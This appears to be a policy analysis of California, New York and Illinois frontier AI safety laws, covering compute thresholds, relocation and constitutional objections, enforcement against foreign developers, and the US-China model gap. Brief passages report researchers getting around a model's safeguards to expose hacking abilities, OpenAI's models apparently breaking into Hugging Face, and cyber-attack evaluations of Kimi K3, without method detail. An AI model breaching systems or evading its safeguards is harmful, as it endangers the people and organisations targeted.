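Chinese developers may soon pass the computation threshold. Moonshot argues in its Kimi K3 technical report that open-weight developers have used too little computation for the main training run and must now use more, as *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* explains. If K3's training used 33 trillion tokens, it took about seven times as much computation as K2's had a year earlier. Another sevenfold increase would bring the next model to about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, over the threshold. Moonshot would then have the light duties, and the full ones if its revenue had also passed $500 million.

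### Computation outside the main training run

Developers now do much of their work on a model after the main training run, and only some of it counts toward the threshold. Reinforcement learning counts because SB 53 includes it by name. Moonshot's report on K3 groups reinforcement learning with computation after deployment, so a company that used those categories to check whether the law applied could get the wrong total.

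Computation that a model uses to answer questions does not count toward the threshold, even though it can make the model more capable. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro outperforms OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on standard reasoning benchmarks when it reasons at the greatest length DeepSeek allows.

Distillation is harder to classify. DeepSeek trained a separate version of V4 for each of several subjects, such as mathematics and coding, and then trained one final model to imitate them. Moonshot did the same with nine "teacher" versions of K3. SB 53 counts later training that a developer applies to an existing model, but it's unclear whether the teachers' training counts toward the final model's total. If the main run took 6 × 10^25 operations and each of nine teachers took 5 × 10^24, including the teachers would bring the total to 1.05 × 10^26 and put the model over the law's threshold.

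Training data can also come from another company's model. Fortune reported that the startup Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate some early training data for its own model, Inkling. SB 53 doesn't mention the computation used to generate such data, so that computation probably doesn't count toward the law's threshold.

The compute total also excludes experiments, unless they are part of the run that produces the model. This may be the largest gap, because the leading companies are "throwing a lot of total compute at experiments", as a researcher put it in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. The article also notes that Grok 4 did not seem much better than the smaller GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. A company could spend a huge research budget on finding an efficient method, then train a very capable model below the threshold. Newsom's objection to SB 1047, that a size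 threshold can miss dangerous models, also applies to SB 53.

### More models over the line, and how the line can move

The threshold is fixed at 10^26 operations, but computing keeps getting cheaper. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* gave a central projection of about 10 notable models above the threshold by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its low and high scenarios for the start of 2027 were about 10 and 80 models.

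The present number may be closer to the low scenario. The central forecast assumed that the computation used in the largest training run would grow 4.6-fold a year. But in July 2026 the largest known training run was still the one for Grok 4, which had been released a year earlier and used barely more computation than Grok 3. Companies may have trained larger models without disclosing them, or they may have spent the money on experiments and reinforcement learning instead.

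The number of models in the forecast is also a poor estimate of how many companies have duties, because one developer can train many models. Epoch AI counted each main training run once, however many versions the developer later released. SB 53 requires developers to publish a new transparency report for every substantially modified version, so there will be more reports than models in the forecast.

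If around 200 models pass the threshold by 2030, many will come from companies far behind the leaders. At a growth rate of 4.6-fold a year, the largest training run would be almost 450 times larger after four years, and a model trained with 10^26 operations would be far smaller than the largest. The laws also count every integer or floating-point operation equally, regardless of precision. Newer chips can do more low-precision operations for the same money, which makes the threshold cheaper to reach. California's legislature said in SB 53 that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The revenue test would still exempt those companies from the heavier duties, but more of them would have to publish basic reports and report incidents.

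SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend to the legislature any changes to these definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can check. Outsiders can currently check only roughly. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* presented estimates of the total computing capacity that five leading developers use, but a company's total capacity doesn't show how much of it went into a particular model.

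The department could reasonably recommend moving the threshold in either direction. Raising it would keep the law focused on the leading developers as computing gets cheaper, while lowering it would bring in efficient models, including Chinese ones. CSIS notes that the EU has a lower threshold and can also designate smaller models directly. Kimi K3 would need about 16 trillion training tokens to pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. Moonshot used roughly that many for K2, so K3 very probably passes. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is just below the threshold if its later training isn't counted.

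Lowering California's threshold to 10^25 operations would only slightly weaken the claim that the law does not bind Chinese rivals, as long as the revenue line stays at $500 million. Moonshot would have to publish a basic report and report serious incidents, but it would not need a safety framework until its revenue passed that line. To impose the full duties on a company of Moonshot's size, California would also have to lower the revenue line. Because the rule applies regardless of nationality, American startups with similar revenue would then have the same duties if they trained models that large.

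Only California's legislature can make these changes, and they would apply only in that state. Until New York and Illinois amended their own laws, the same model could be a frontier model in one state but not in another.

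## Whether moving away escapes the laws, and whether developers have moved

The about five companies subject to the full duties all have major operations in the San Francisco Bay Area, so the relocation claim is mostly about California. Moving would help a company only if the law stopped applying once it left. The three enacted laws have market-based reach, meaning they apply mainly to whoever offers a model in the state, wherever the company is based. Only New York's legislature wrote this down clearly.

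### What each text says about location

The amended RAISE Act applies to a frontier model only if it is "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, at least "in part", according to the New York State Senate's text. A company deploys a model when it lets outsiders use, copy or modify it, so the law would still cover a company that moved its headquarters but kept selling to New Yorkers.

To escape the act, the company would have to stop both selling and developing its models in New York. A few engineers working on the model from Brooklyn might count as developing it "in part" in the state. The word "operating" is broader still, because the clause does not say who must operate the model. A customer who ran it on a server in Albany might bring it under the act even if the developer had never dealt with anyone in New York.

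New York's law is the easiest of the three to avoid in part, because the clause applies to models rather than companies. A developer could keep one risky model out of New York, sell its others there and have no duties for the one it held back.

California's SB 53 has no such clause. In AGORA's copy, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started training a large enough model, and deploying a model means making it available to a third party anywhere. Read literally, the law would bind a Texas company with no customers in California. A court would probably not apply it that broadly, because California courts presume that a state statute does not govern conduct wholly outside the state unless the legislature clearly intended it to. The state's supreme court applied this presumption in *Sullivan v. Oracle*, a 2011 case about overtime pay.

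SB 53 most likely covers models offered to Californians. Crowell & Moring reads all three laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in one of the states, or "effectively, any major frontier developer in the world".

Moving might still free a company from some of SB 53. Its whistleblower rules are in the state's Labor Code, and a court might not apply them to employees who work in Austin. The law also requires regular summaries of the risks from using models in-house, and California would have a weaker claim to those if all that use took place in Texas. Moving would not have the same effect on the requirements for a safety framework and transparency reports, because they concern a product that the company would still be selling to Californians.

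Illinois sets a geographic limit on only one duty, filing a disclosure statement, which the Illinois General Assembly's text qualifies with the words "in whole or in part in this State." The sections on safety frameworks, audits and incident reports have no such limit. A developer could argue that the legislature meant the limit to apply throughout, while the state could argue that the omission was deliberate. Either way, a developer with customers in Illinois is covered. No developer known to have the full duties is based in Illinois, so few could move their headquarters out of the state.

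SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), put no geographic limit on developers either. Its clearest reference to location concerned harm, since it defined critical infrastructure by how its loss would affect security, health or safety "in the state".

Wiener argued that the bill would still apply to a company that left the state, according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. He was probably right about releasing a model to Californians, but less clearly right about the bill's other duties, many of which began before training. A company that had moved to Texas and trained its models there could have argued that California had no authority to regulate the training.

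The bill would also have let a court hold affiliated companies all responsible if they had arranged their corporate structure to limit liability unreasonably and this would have frustrated the state's recovery. A developer therefore couldn't have counted on avoiding liability by placing its models in a Nevada subsidiary with no money. The rule would not have applied to a company that actually relocated.

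| Measure | Limit on location | If headquarters move but sales in the state continue | If development and sales both leave the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | None for developers | Probably bound, with doubt about the duties before training | Probably free |
| SB 53 | None | Bound, with doubt about whistleblower and in-house duties | Probably free |
| RAISE Act | Model must be developed, deployed or operating in New York | Bound | Free, unless someone else operates the model there |
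| SB 315 | Only in the duty to file a disclosure statement | Bound | Probably free |

A developer that wants to avoid these laws therefore has to give up customers. Whether that makes sense depends on how much those customers are worth.

### What leaving the market would cost

Suppose a developer earns half its revenue in the United States, and each state's share of that half roughly matches its share of the national economy. California would supply about 14% of the developer's US revenue, or 7% of its total revenue. A company at the $500 million revenue threshold would lose about $35 million a year if it stopped selling in California, and a company with $10 billion in revenue would lose about $700 million.

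| Market given up | Share of US revenue (assumed) | Yearly loss at $500 million in revenue | Yearly loss at $10 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 14% | $35 million | $700 million |
| New York | 8% | $20 million | $400 million |
| Illinois | 4% | $10 million | $200 million |
| All three | 26% | $65 million | $1.3 billion |

Under SB 53, the smaller company would have to commit 35 violations a year, each drawing the maximum $1 million fine, before the fines matched the revenue it would lose by leaving California. In New York, where later violations can cost $3 million each, it would take eight.

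Lost revenue overstates the loss, because a company that stops serving customers also stops paying to serve them. If the smaller company spends 60 cents to earn each dollar, leaving California would cost it $14 million a year in profit. The cost of compliance also has to be assumed, because opponents have not produced a reliable estimate. A $3 million audit and 20 specialists at $300,000 each would cost $9 million. That is less than the lost profit, but close enough that a much more demanding law could make withdrawal worthwhile for a company of this size. The company with $10 billion in revenue would lose $280 million in profit, far more than any plausible cost of compliance.

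Two other factors would make withdrawal less attractive. Many business customers have staff in several states, and a national bank would not want an AI system that its San Francisco office couldn't use. The developer would also save less than the full $9 million, because New York and Illinois would still require most of the same work.

SB 1047's penalties could have exceeded the profit a company would lose by withdrawing from California. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, they could have reached $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one, plus damages, compared with the $280 million in yearly profit that the larger company would lose by withdrawing. But the penalties would have applied only after harm or an imminent threat to public safety, and a developer that expected to cause either would have faced more serious problems than a fine. A cautious company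 would more plausibly have kept a single risky model out of California, as some people feared developers would do in New York.

### The constitutional objection

A state law that applies to any product offered in the state, wherever its developer is based, affects how companies behave in other states. Trump complained about this in his executive order, and opponents also have a constitutional argument based on the dormant Commerce Clause. Courts have inferred this limit on what states can do from Congress's constitutional power to regulate trade between the states, and it applies even when Congress has not acted.

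Andreessen Horowitz has made the most detailed case against the frontier laws on this ground. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) divide the doctrine into three rules. A state may not favor its own businesses over outsiders. It may not impose a burden on interstate trade that is clearly excessive compared with the local benefit, a test known as *Pike* balancing after a 1970 case. It may not regulate conduct entirely outside its borders. They concede that the first rule matters little here, because few AI bills openly discriminate against companies from other states.

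In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the leading recent case on state laws that affect business in other states, the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens. The ban applied wherever the farm was, and almost all the pork Californians eat comes from other states. All nine justices rejected the idea that a state law is automatically invalid because it has large practical effects elsewhere. The court also noted that farmers could change all their operations, keep a separate line of compliant pigs for California, or stop selling there.

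Perault and Ramaswamy argue that AI developers have none of these choices. A developer can't easily guarantee that nobody will use its model in a given state, and if it publishes the weights, it can't control where they go. It can't keep a separate compliant product line, because a safety framework describes how the company handles a model it sells everywhere. It may not be able to pass the cost on to customers, since all the leading models have free versions. They also doubt the laws' benefits, because the laws require paperwork and do not forbid anything dangerous.

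They were writing in September 2025 about the first version of the RAISE Act, among other bills, and Hochul's rewrite removed some of their best examples. They warned that New York could block a small developer in Washington State from releasing an open model, but the final act has no ban on releases and would not fine a company that small. They also complained that a company could come under New York's law because of money it had spent on training in other states. A similar objection applies to the final act, because its revenue test counts sales made anywhere in the world.

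Some lawyers doubt that the objection would succeed in court. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that after *Ross* a state law is not invalid merely because it has effects beyond the state's borders, and that most state AI laws do not favor local developers. Courts have also upheld state rules on what internet providers may offer. The firm adds that AI models may be easier to "geofence", or restrict by a user's location, than other online content. The law professors Jack Goldsmith and Eugene Volokh argued in a 2023 article, *State Regulation of Online Behavior*, that states have much more room to regulate an online service when it can detect where its users are.

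Geofencing only partly answers the objection to the frontier laws. It lets a developer of a closed model leave New York, one of the choices the court mentioned in *Ross*, but it doesn't let the developer comply for New Yorkers alone. A state can require a chatbot to show a warning only to its own residents, but a company can't protect a model's weights from theft for only those residents. Perault and Ramaswamy are right that these laws govern one process with national effects.

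They could have read *Ross* more favorably to their own side. They write that a majority found the burden on trade insufficient, but only four justices did. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, whose vote completed the majority, thought the pork producers had plausibly described a substantial burden. She voted to uphold the law because she did not think a court could weigh that burden against a moral objection to cruelty. Counting the four dissenters, five justices were willing to treat the burden as substantial. A challenger could argue that a court can weigh the benefit of AI safety, unlike a moral objection.

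The challenger would then have to show that the burden is heavy. The dissenters in *Ross* pointed to a 9.2% increase in price. The $9 million assumed above is 1.8% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and 0.09% for one with $10 billion. A state could add that the leading developers had adopted safety frameworks before any law required them, and that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois law. A challenge to the enacted laws therefore looks unlikely to succeed, although a court might narrow them. MultiState thinks New York's scope clause could help the RAISE Act survive.

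No court is known to have ruled on this question for a frontier law. According to Ropes & Gray, a company can sue before it is fined, asking a federal court to stop a state official from enforcing an unconstitutional law if there is a "credible threat" of enforcement. On April 9, 2026, xAI sued to challenge Colorado's law on automated decisions, and the Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later. Colorado's attorney general agreed that same day to pause enforcement, and the court blocked enforcement three days after that, according to the Washington Legal Foundation. Suing cost xAI far less than leaving Colorado would have. No company with full duties under SB 53 is known to have challenged it this way.

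### Why the two objections conflict

Opponents have trouble using the relocation claim and the constitutional objection together. Other states have more reason to complain about a law the further it reaches, but companies also gain less by moving away from it. Perault and Ramaswamy describe "burdens that companies can't escape by simply choosing to exit a state". If they are right, the warnings that these laws will drive developers away are mostly wrong, because leaving would not help. An opponent could still make the much weaker prediction that founders will leave out of frustration or by mistake.

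Supporters have a similar problem, because Wiener's answer to the relocation claim depended on SB 1047 covering companies in other states, and covering them exposes a law to lawsuits. If legislators narrow a law to protect it from challenge, they may also let developers avoid it by moving.

A partly successful court challenge to SB 53 could make the relocation claim true. The law has a severability clause, so if a judge blocked one application of it, the rest would stay in force. If a judge ruled that California could regulate only developers located there, companies in San Francisco would keep their duties while a competitor in Austin had none, and moving to Austin would make sense. A judge would more likely limit the law to models offered in California, in which case it would still cover a company that moved, as long as the company kept its Californian customers.

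### Developers that a state cannot easily reach

A state law may apply to a foreign developer, but the state could have trouble collecting a fine from it. An American developer that moved to Texas would still have customers, bank accounts and contracts within reach of American courts, while a foreign developer might have none of these. No Chinese developer is known to exceed both thresholds yet, so the problem is hypothetical, but a larger training run could make it real.

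If a company in Hangzhou did pass both thresholds and offered its model to Californians without publishing a safety framework, the attorney general would have to sue to fine it, because none of the three laws lets an official impose this kind of fine directly. The court papers would have to go through China's government under an international treaty on serving legal documents, which can take many months. If the company ignored the case, California could win by default. But courts generally refuse to collect another country's penalties, so a Chinese court would be very unlikely to enforce the judgment, and California could collect only from any property the company had in the United States.

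A company like Alibaba is in a different position because it has business interests in the United States and would not want an unpaid judgment there. The state might still have trouble collecting from a related company, because the enacted laws count affiliates' revenue toward the $500 million threshold but do not automatically make affiliates share the developer's liability. SB 1047's rule on corporate structures would have helped the state collect, but later legislators did not copy it.

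The enacted laws also give states little power to keep a model off the market. New York forbids large developers from deploying a model without a current disclosure statement, but the specific penalty for failing to file is another fine. No provision lets the state order an app store, cloud company or model-hosting website to remove a model. States have more control over their own purchases and equipment. In February 2025, Hochul banned DeepSeek's app from New York government devices, a ban that did not require the company's cooperation.

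Open-weight models are even harder for states to regulate, because copies of the weights keep working whatever happens to the developer. A state can still fine an American company that publishes weights, as Meta has done, if the company fails to publish a transparency report. It has little power to penalize a foreign company that publishes the same kind of model but has no American assets.

This gap in enforcement supports the claim that the laws leave Chinese rivals unbound, and does so more strongly than the wording of the laws does, but it doesn't support the claim that the laws drive developers away. An American developer could gain the same protection from enforcement only by moving its people and assets abroad and giving up any American business that a court could reach, which would cost far more than leaving California.

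### Whether anyone has left

No frontier developer is known to have left California because of SB 1047 or SB 53, or to have withheld a model from residents of California, New York or Illinois because of these laws. OpenAI predicted in 2024 that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California. It still has its headquarters in San Francisco, as does Anthropic.

xAI comes closest to an exception, since its parent company, SpaceX, is now based in Texas. But Elon Musk announced SpaceX's move in July 2024, before xAI was part of it, and gave a different reason. He called a California law on whether schools must tell parents about a child's gender identity "the final straw". Six weeks later he wrote that the state should probably pass SB 1047. An owner who really did move companies out of California therefore supported the bill that was supposed to drive them away.

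xAI also shows how little a Texas address changes. It published a safety framework of the kind SB 53 requires, even though its parent is in another state. The example isn't a clean test, because xAI has kept offices in Palo Alto and SB 53 would cover any models it develops there.

OpenAI reportedly considered leaving California in 2025 because of its corporate restructuring, not AI safety laws. In September, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI executives had discussed moving if state officials blocked the company's plan to become a more conventional for-profit company. California's attorney general was reviewing the plan because OpenAI began as a charity and he oversees charitable assets. OpenAI said it had no plans to leave. In October, a month after Newsom signed SB 53, the attorney general announced that he would not oppose the restructuring and that OpenAI had committed to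 staying in the state.

The episode supports part of the relocation claim, since executives at a leading developer were apparently willing to talk about moving when they thought the state might threaten the company's future. It also suggests that the threat has to be large. Billions of dollars in investment depended on the restructuring, and a law that requires safety documents is not known to have led to similar talk.

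A proposed tax on billionaires makes it harder to tell whether SB 53 led anyone to leave California. A health workers' union proposed a ballot measure for a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of people worth more than $1 billion who were living in the state on January 1, 2026. Around that date, news outlets reported that several very rich residents were cutting ties with California, including Google's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. Because SB 53 took effect on the same day, anyone who simply counted departures before and after it could easily blame the law for moves prompted by the tax proposal.

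Because the tax depends on where a person lives, a founder could avoid it by moving to Florida and leaving the company where it was. That move would not change the company's obligations under SB 53, which depend on what the company does. Google itself did not move its headquarters.

Companies' spending, like the lack of departures, suggests that the legislation has not driven developers away. OpenAI leased more than 300,000 additional square feet of offices in San Francisco in 2024, the year it warned against SB 1047. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it had raised $30 billion, about six weeks after SB 53 took effect. Investors evidently did not see the law as a serious threat to the San Francisco company, although they were investing in its worldwide business rather than in California specifically.

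New York provides a more direct test of the claim that developers will withdraw from states that regulate them. In November 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for data centers in New York and Texas. The New York legislature had already passed the stricter version of the RAISE Act, and Hochul had not yet signed or changed it. A model that runs in a New York data center is operating in the state, so Anthropic was accepting a connection to New York that it could have avoided. But the plan is limited evidence against the claim, because Anthropic favors safety laws in general and companies choose data center sites mainly for power and land. Since power and land matter most, the many data centers that California companies are building in Texas do not show that those companies are fleeing regulation.

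Hiring data are less useful, because the job-posting figures that Newsom's office cited are from 2024, before SB 53. A better test would compare the growth of each frontier developer's staff in California with its growth elsewhere, before and after January 2026. That comparison would still miss founders who decided not to start a company in the state.

In CalMatters' *California shouldn’t buy Big Tech talking point*, Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode Justice, a supporter of the laws, argued that founders stay because startups have a much better chance of great success in Silicon Valley than anywhere else in the country. He gave no figures, but investors and experienced engineers are concentrated there, and a company that moves away loses easy access to them for as long as it is gone. Moving is worthwhile only if a law burdens the company more than that loss would. SB 53 probably doesn't,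 at least for a startup that has no duties under it.

### What the record can say about SB 1047

The absence of departures is reasonable evidence against opponents' claim that SB 53, now in force for eleven months, would drive developers away. It is weaker evidence about the New York and Illinois laws, which take effect in January 2027, although a company that planned to leave would probably have started preparing by now.

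The fact that nobody left is weak evidence about the effect SB 1047 would have had. Newsom vetoed the bill less than eight months after Wiener introduced it, so no company ever had to choose between complying and leaving. A developer that disliked the bill had good reason to lobby and wait before paying to move. SB 53 also lacks the provisions in SB 1047 that worried developers most. Opponents of SB 1047 can fairly say that developers stayed because it was vetoed.

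The later record adds little evidence about whether developers would have left under SB 1047, because both sides should have expected a mild law like SB 53 to drive nobody away. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that developers are sensitive enough to regulation that they would have left under SB 1047. The chance that at least one would leave during the first year of a law like SB 53 might be 10% if developers are that sensitive and 1% if they are not. After a year with no departures, the probability that they are that sensitive falls only to about 48%.

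A better test of whether state AI safety laws drive developers away may come if California passes the bill with "speed limits" on AI that its attorney general has just proposed. That law might delay developers' work by months.

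## Whether the laws help Chinese developers

State AI safety laws can slow a developer even if it stays in California. The claim that they will help China overtake the United States holds only if complying is a substantial burden, that burden delays the work that determines how fast AI advances, and the delay is large compared with the American lead. There is plenty of evidence about the lead, some about the burden and very little about the delay.

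### What compliance costs

The paperwork is the smaller part of a developer's safety spending. Writing a safety framework takes staff time, most of it in the first year. Incident reports take little work until an incident happens, and then they take time from the people handling it. Illinois's audit will add a fee and more staff time from 2028. A company can do nearly all of this work while its next model is training.

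The safety work described in the paperwork costs much more than the paperwork itself, because testing models, monitoring them and guarding their weights take computing power and scarce researchers. The state laws affect this work mainly by making companies keep their own promises. A company that would have kept them anyway loses nothing, but under SB 53 a company that wants to drop an expensive precaution because a competitor is catching up must publish the change and justify it. That requirement is probably the most likely way for a disclosure law to cause a real delay.

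Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog essay by a supporter of safety rules, roughly estimates what such rules would cost. It puts the yearly budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities, at $5 million and $15 million, and assumes that a large company would spend $25 million on similar work. That $25 million is a thousandth of the $25 billion the essay uses as a low estimate for training GPT-6. People who work at AI companies suggested a figure ten times higher, about 1% of training costs, after including staff, complexity and delay.

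The estimate rests on informal conversations and a very high forecast of training costs. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, $25 million of testing would be 2.5% of the training cost. But the estimate includes tests that the leading developers ran before any state law existed, so it overstates what the laws added.

The best evidence that safety work can slow a developer comes from OpenAI. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI tightened security around training and testing and paused some internal work on its Astra model. In August 2026, the company said the new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Opponents of state laws can fairly quote that. But the safeguards went beyond what SB 53 required, which is why OpenAI was asking California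 to add monitoring during development to the law. The delays followed a security failure, and they show the burden that safeguards can impose, not the burden of the state's paperwork.

### What has delayed American models

The clearest government limits on American models in 2026 were federal. On June 12 the government barred people who were not US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, CSIS reports. According to Fortune, it did so after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards that exposed Mythos's hacking abilities. Fortune described the controls as temporary. Federal officials also initially told OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to selected partners. SB 53, the only state frontier law in force, does not give California the power to impose either restriction.

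Some security specialists thought that restricting access to the best American models would help China. *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (Axios, 2026) cites one researcher who said that, as Chinese models improved, such restrictions could leave defenders less able to anticipate attacks. That is a serious objection to restricted releases, but publishing a safety framework doesn't restrict anyone's access.

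Delaying a release also need not slow development, because the company can keep using the model in-house, including for research. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview by February 24, 2026, six weeks before its limited launch. Outsiders compare models by release date, so holding one back can make China appear closer without slowing American research.

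Anthropic's decision to postpone a training run is more relevant to the overtaking claim. On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the main training run, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" because US companies are "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead of Chinese models". If the delay reduced the lead by the full six weeks, a lead of 6 to 12 months would shrink by between 12% and 23%.

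The actual effect is probably much smaller. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days. Only one company delayed a run, and its American competitors carried on. The forecasters believe that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, so they have some reason to see six weeks as trivial. Their estimate is also about when dangerous capabilities would arrive, which is related to the gap with China but not the same.

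This comparison supports opponents' argument in one respect, because a state law applies to all of the leading American developers at once and no American competitor would escape a delay it caused. A law that delayed them all by six weeks could shorten the American lead by nearly six weeks. However, none of the duties in the enacted laws appears capable of causing such a delay, since none requires a developer to wait before training.

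The closest thing to an estimate of how much time safety work takes is a guess by scaling01 that American developers' lead could be a month longer than it appears because they test more thoroughly. The guess concerns testing in general. The leading companies tested their models before SB 53 took effect, so the law can account for only part of any such delay.

### How many months China trails

Researchers usually measure the gap by how long ago an American model was as good as the best Chinese model. The result depends on which tests they use. Using its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale and adjusts for their difficulty, Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average from 2023 to the end of 2025. In April 2026, CAISI (2026), the federal center that tests AI models, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind.

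Moonshot's Kimi K3 cast doubt on these estimates in July. It beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a ranking of front-end coding, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had reset the race overnight. Fortune reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model this strong until early 2027.

scaling01 checked whether the lead had really gone. On a preliminary score for the Epoch index, K3 fell between two American models released roughly four and five months earlier. On an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which gives more weight to short coding problems and agent tasks, it was less than two months behind. The choice of index therefore changed the answer by a factor of more than three.

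Chinese models do worse at hacking than American ones. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI tested K3 on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In another test, of 41 software flaws, K3 never gained full control of the target, and the best American models did so 20 times on average. But this gap has narrowed too. The British institute found open-weight models six to ten months behind through most of 2025 and estimated a shorter lag in 2026 (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*).

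Estimates from the autumn still disagree on how far Chinese models trail. Tom's Hardware put the lag at four months for open-weight models in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, an article on a report by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on copying could widen the gap.

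| Estimate | What it compares | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese and US models on a general index | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models on a set of benchmarks | About 8 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, reported by Clark, July 2026 | Two Chinese open-weight models and closed models on hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months |
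| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 and US models on the Epoch index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 and US models on the Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Mozilla, reported by Tom's Hardware, September 2026 | Chinese open-weight models and US models | 4 months |
| Ahmed, November 2026 | Where Chinese models may end up | Up to 9 months |

Some reports give the gap as a percentage instead. Caixin Global (2026) reported Stanford's finding that the top American and Chinese models were 2.7% apart in performance, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference at around 3% in October. Comparing a percentage with a delay requires knowing how quickly scores rise. On a test where the leaders are near the maximum, a 3% difference could represent a year's work.

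The estimates in months are also uncertain. scaling01's 90% interval for K3's score on the Epoch index is 4.3 points wide. According to Epoch AI, the best models gain about 14 points a year, so that interval equals almost four months of progress. The July estimates also leave out OpenAI's Astra, which the company was still describing as an upcoming model in August.

A more useful measure for the overtaking claim may be how long Chinese developers will need to match today's best American model, because American developers could make no progress for that long before losing their lead. scaling01 projected from a trend line that Chinese models would reach the level of Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its launch, with a 90% range of about nine to 14 months. The forecast could easily be wrong, but it suggests that American developers had more time than a lag of four or five months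 implies.

### Putting cost and lead in the same units

The Astral Codex Ten essay assumes that the United States has about ten times as much computing power as China, and that this is worth a lead of one to two years. On that assumption, an increase in training costs can be converted into lost time:

time lost ≈ T × log10(1 + c)

T is the time a tenfold computing advantage is worth, and c is the fractional increase in cost. If T is 12 to 24 months, a 1% increase in cost sets the United States back by about one and a half to three days.

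| Change | Time lost from the US lead |
|---|---|
| Training costs rise by 1% | 2 to 3 days |
| Training costs rise by 2% | 3 to 6 days |
| Training costs rise by 10% | 15 to 30 days |
| Training costs double | 4 to 7 months |
| The US computing advantage falls from tenfold to twofold | 8 to 17 months |

This conversion is crude. It treats every burden as money that a developer would otherwise have spent on a larger model, but a rule might also take up the time of researchers whom money can't quickly replace. It also implies that a tenfold advantage should produce a lead of at least a year, but the gap measured in tests is four to eight months. Either Chinese developers must be making up the difference by copying American work or using their chips more efficiently, or American companies must be holding back their best models.

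Still, the table suggests that a law would have to roughly double training costs to erase a US lead of four to seven months. The essay estimates that the rules in SB 53 and the RAISE Act would add about 1%. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, the lead would shrink by a month or less.

### Chips and copied models

Chip policy could change the gap far more than any of the state laws. The essay cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if no chips were smuggled. Smuggling at the usual rate would cut the ratio to ten, and allowing sales of advanced American chips to China would cut it to about two. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic at a Senate hearing on December 2, 2025, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor within American control.

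Six days later, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. The H200 is much more powerful than the chips Nvidia had designed to comply with export limits. Three days later, he signed the executive order against state AI laws, which he justified by the need to win the AI race.

The two decisions are hard to reconcile if the aim is to preserve a lead in frontier models. Trump's adviser David Sacks has the same difficulty, because he opposed safety regulation and also questioned whether selling AI chips abroad would harm the United States. His side argues that China will build its own chips faster if it can't buy American ones, and that American companies gain when the world depends on their technology. Astral Codex Ten replies that China has long been determined to make its own chips and would do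 so either way. Even if Sacks is right about chips, his argument makes the contest one for market share, so he would need to show that publishing a safety framework makes American companies lose customers.

Some of those who invoked China were consistent. OpenAI warned in March 2025 that state laws would help Chinese competitors, and in the same submission supported keeping chip controls on China. Anthropic has supported both the state laws and the controls, and in *2028 AI leadership* it also backed measures against copying American models. Chip controls hold back some of Anthropic's competitors, so it also has a commercial interest in them.

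Distillation lets a Chinese developer copy an American model by training on its outputs. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's model, according to The Decoder. Anthropic has said it traced such campaigns to Chinese companies. scaling01 found that Chinese developers' scores on the Artificial Analysis index had risen faster than American ones since the autumn of 2025, and suggested copying as one explanation. Other possible explanations are that catching up is easier than leading, that companies can train for popular benchmarks, and that scaling01 looked at the two fastest-growing Chinese companies. Nobody outside those companies knows how much of their progress came from copying.

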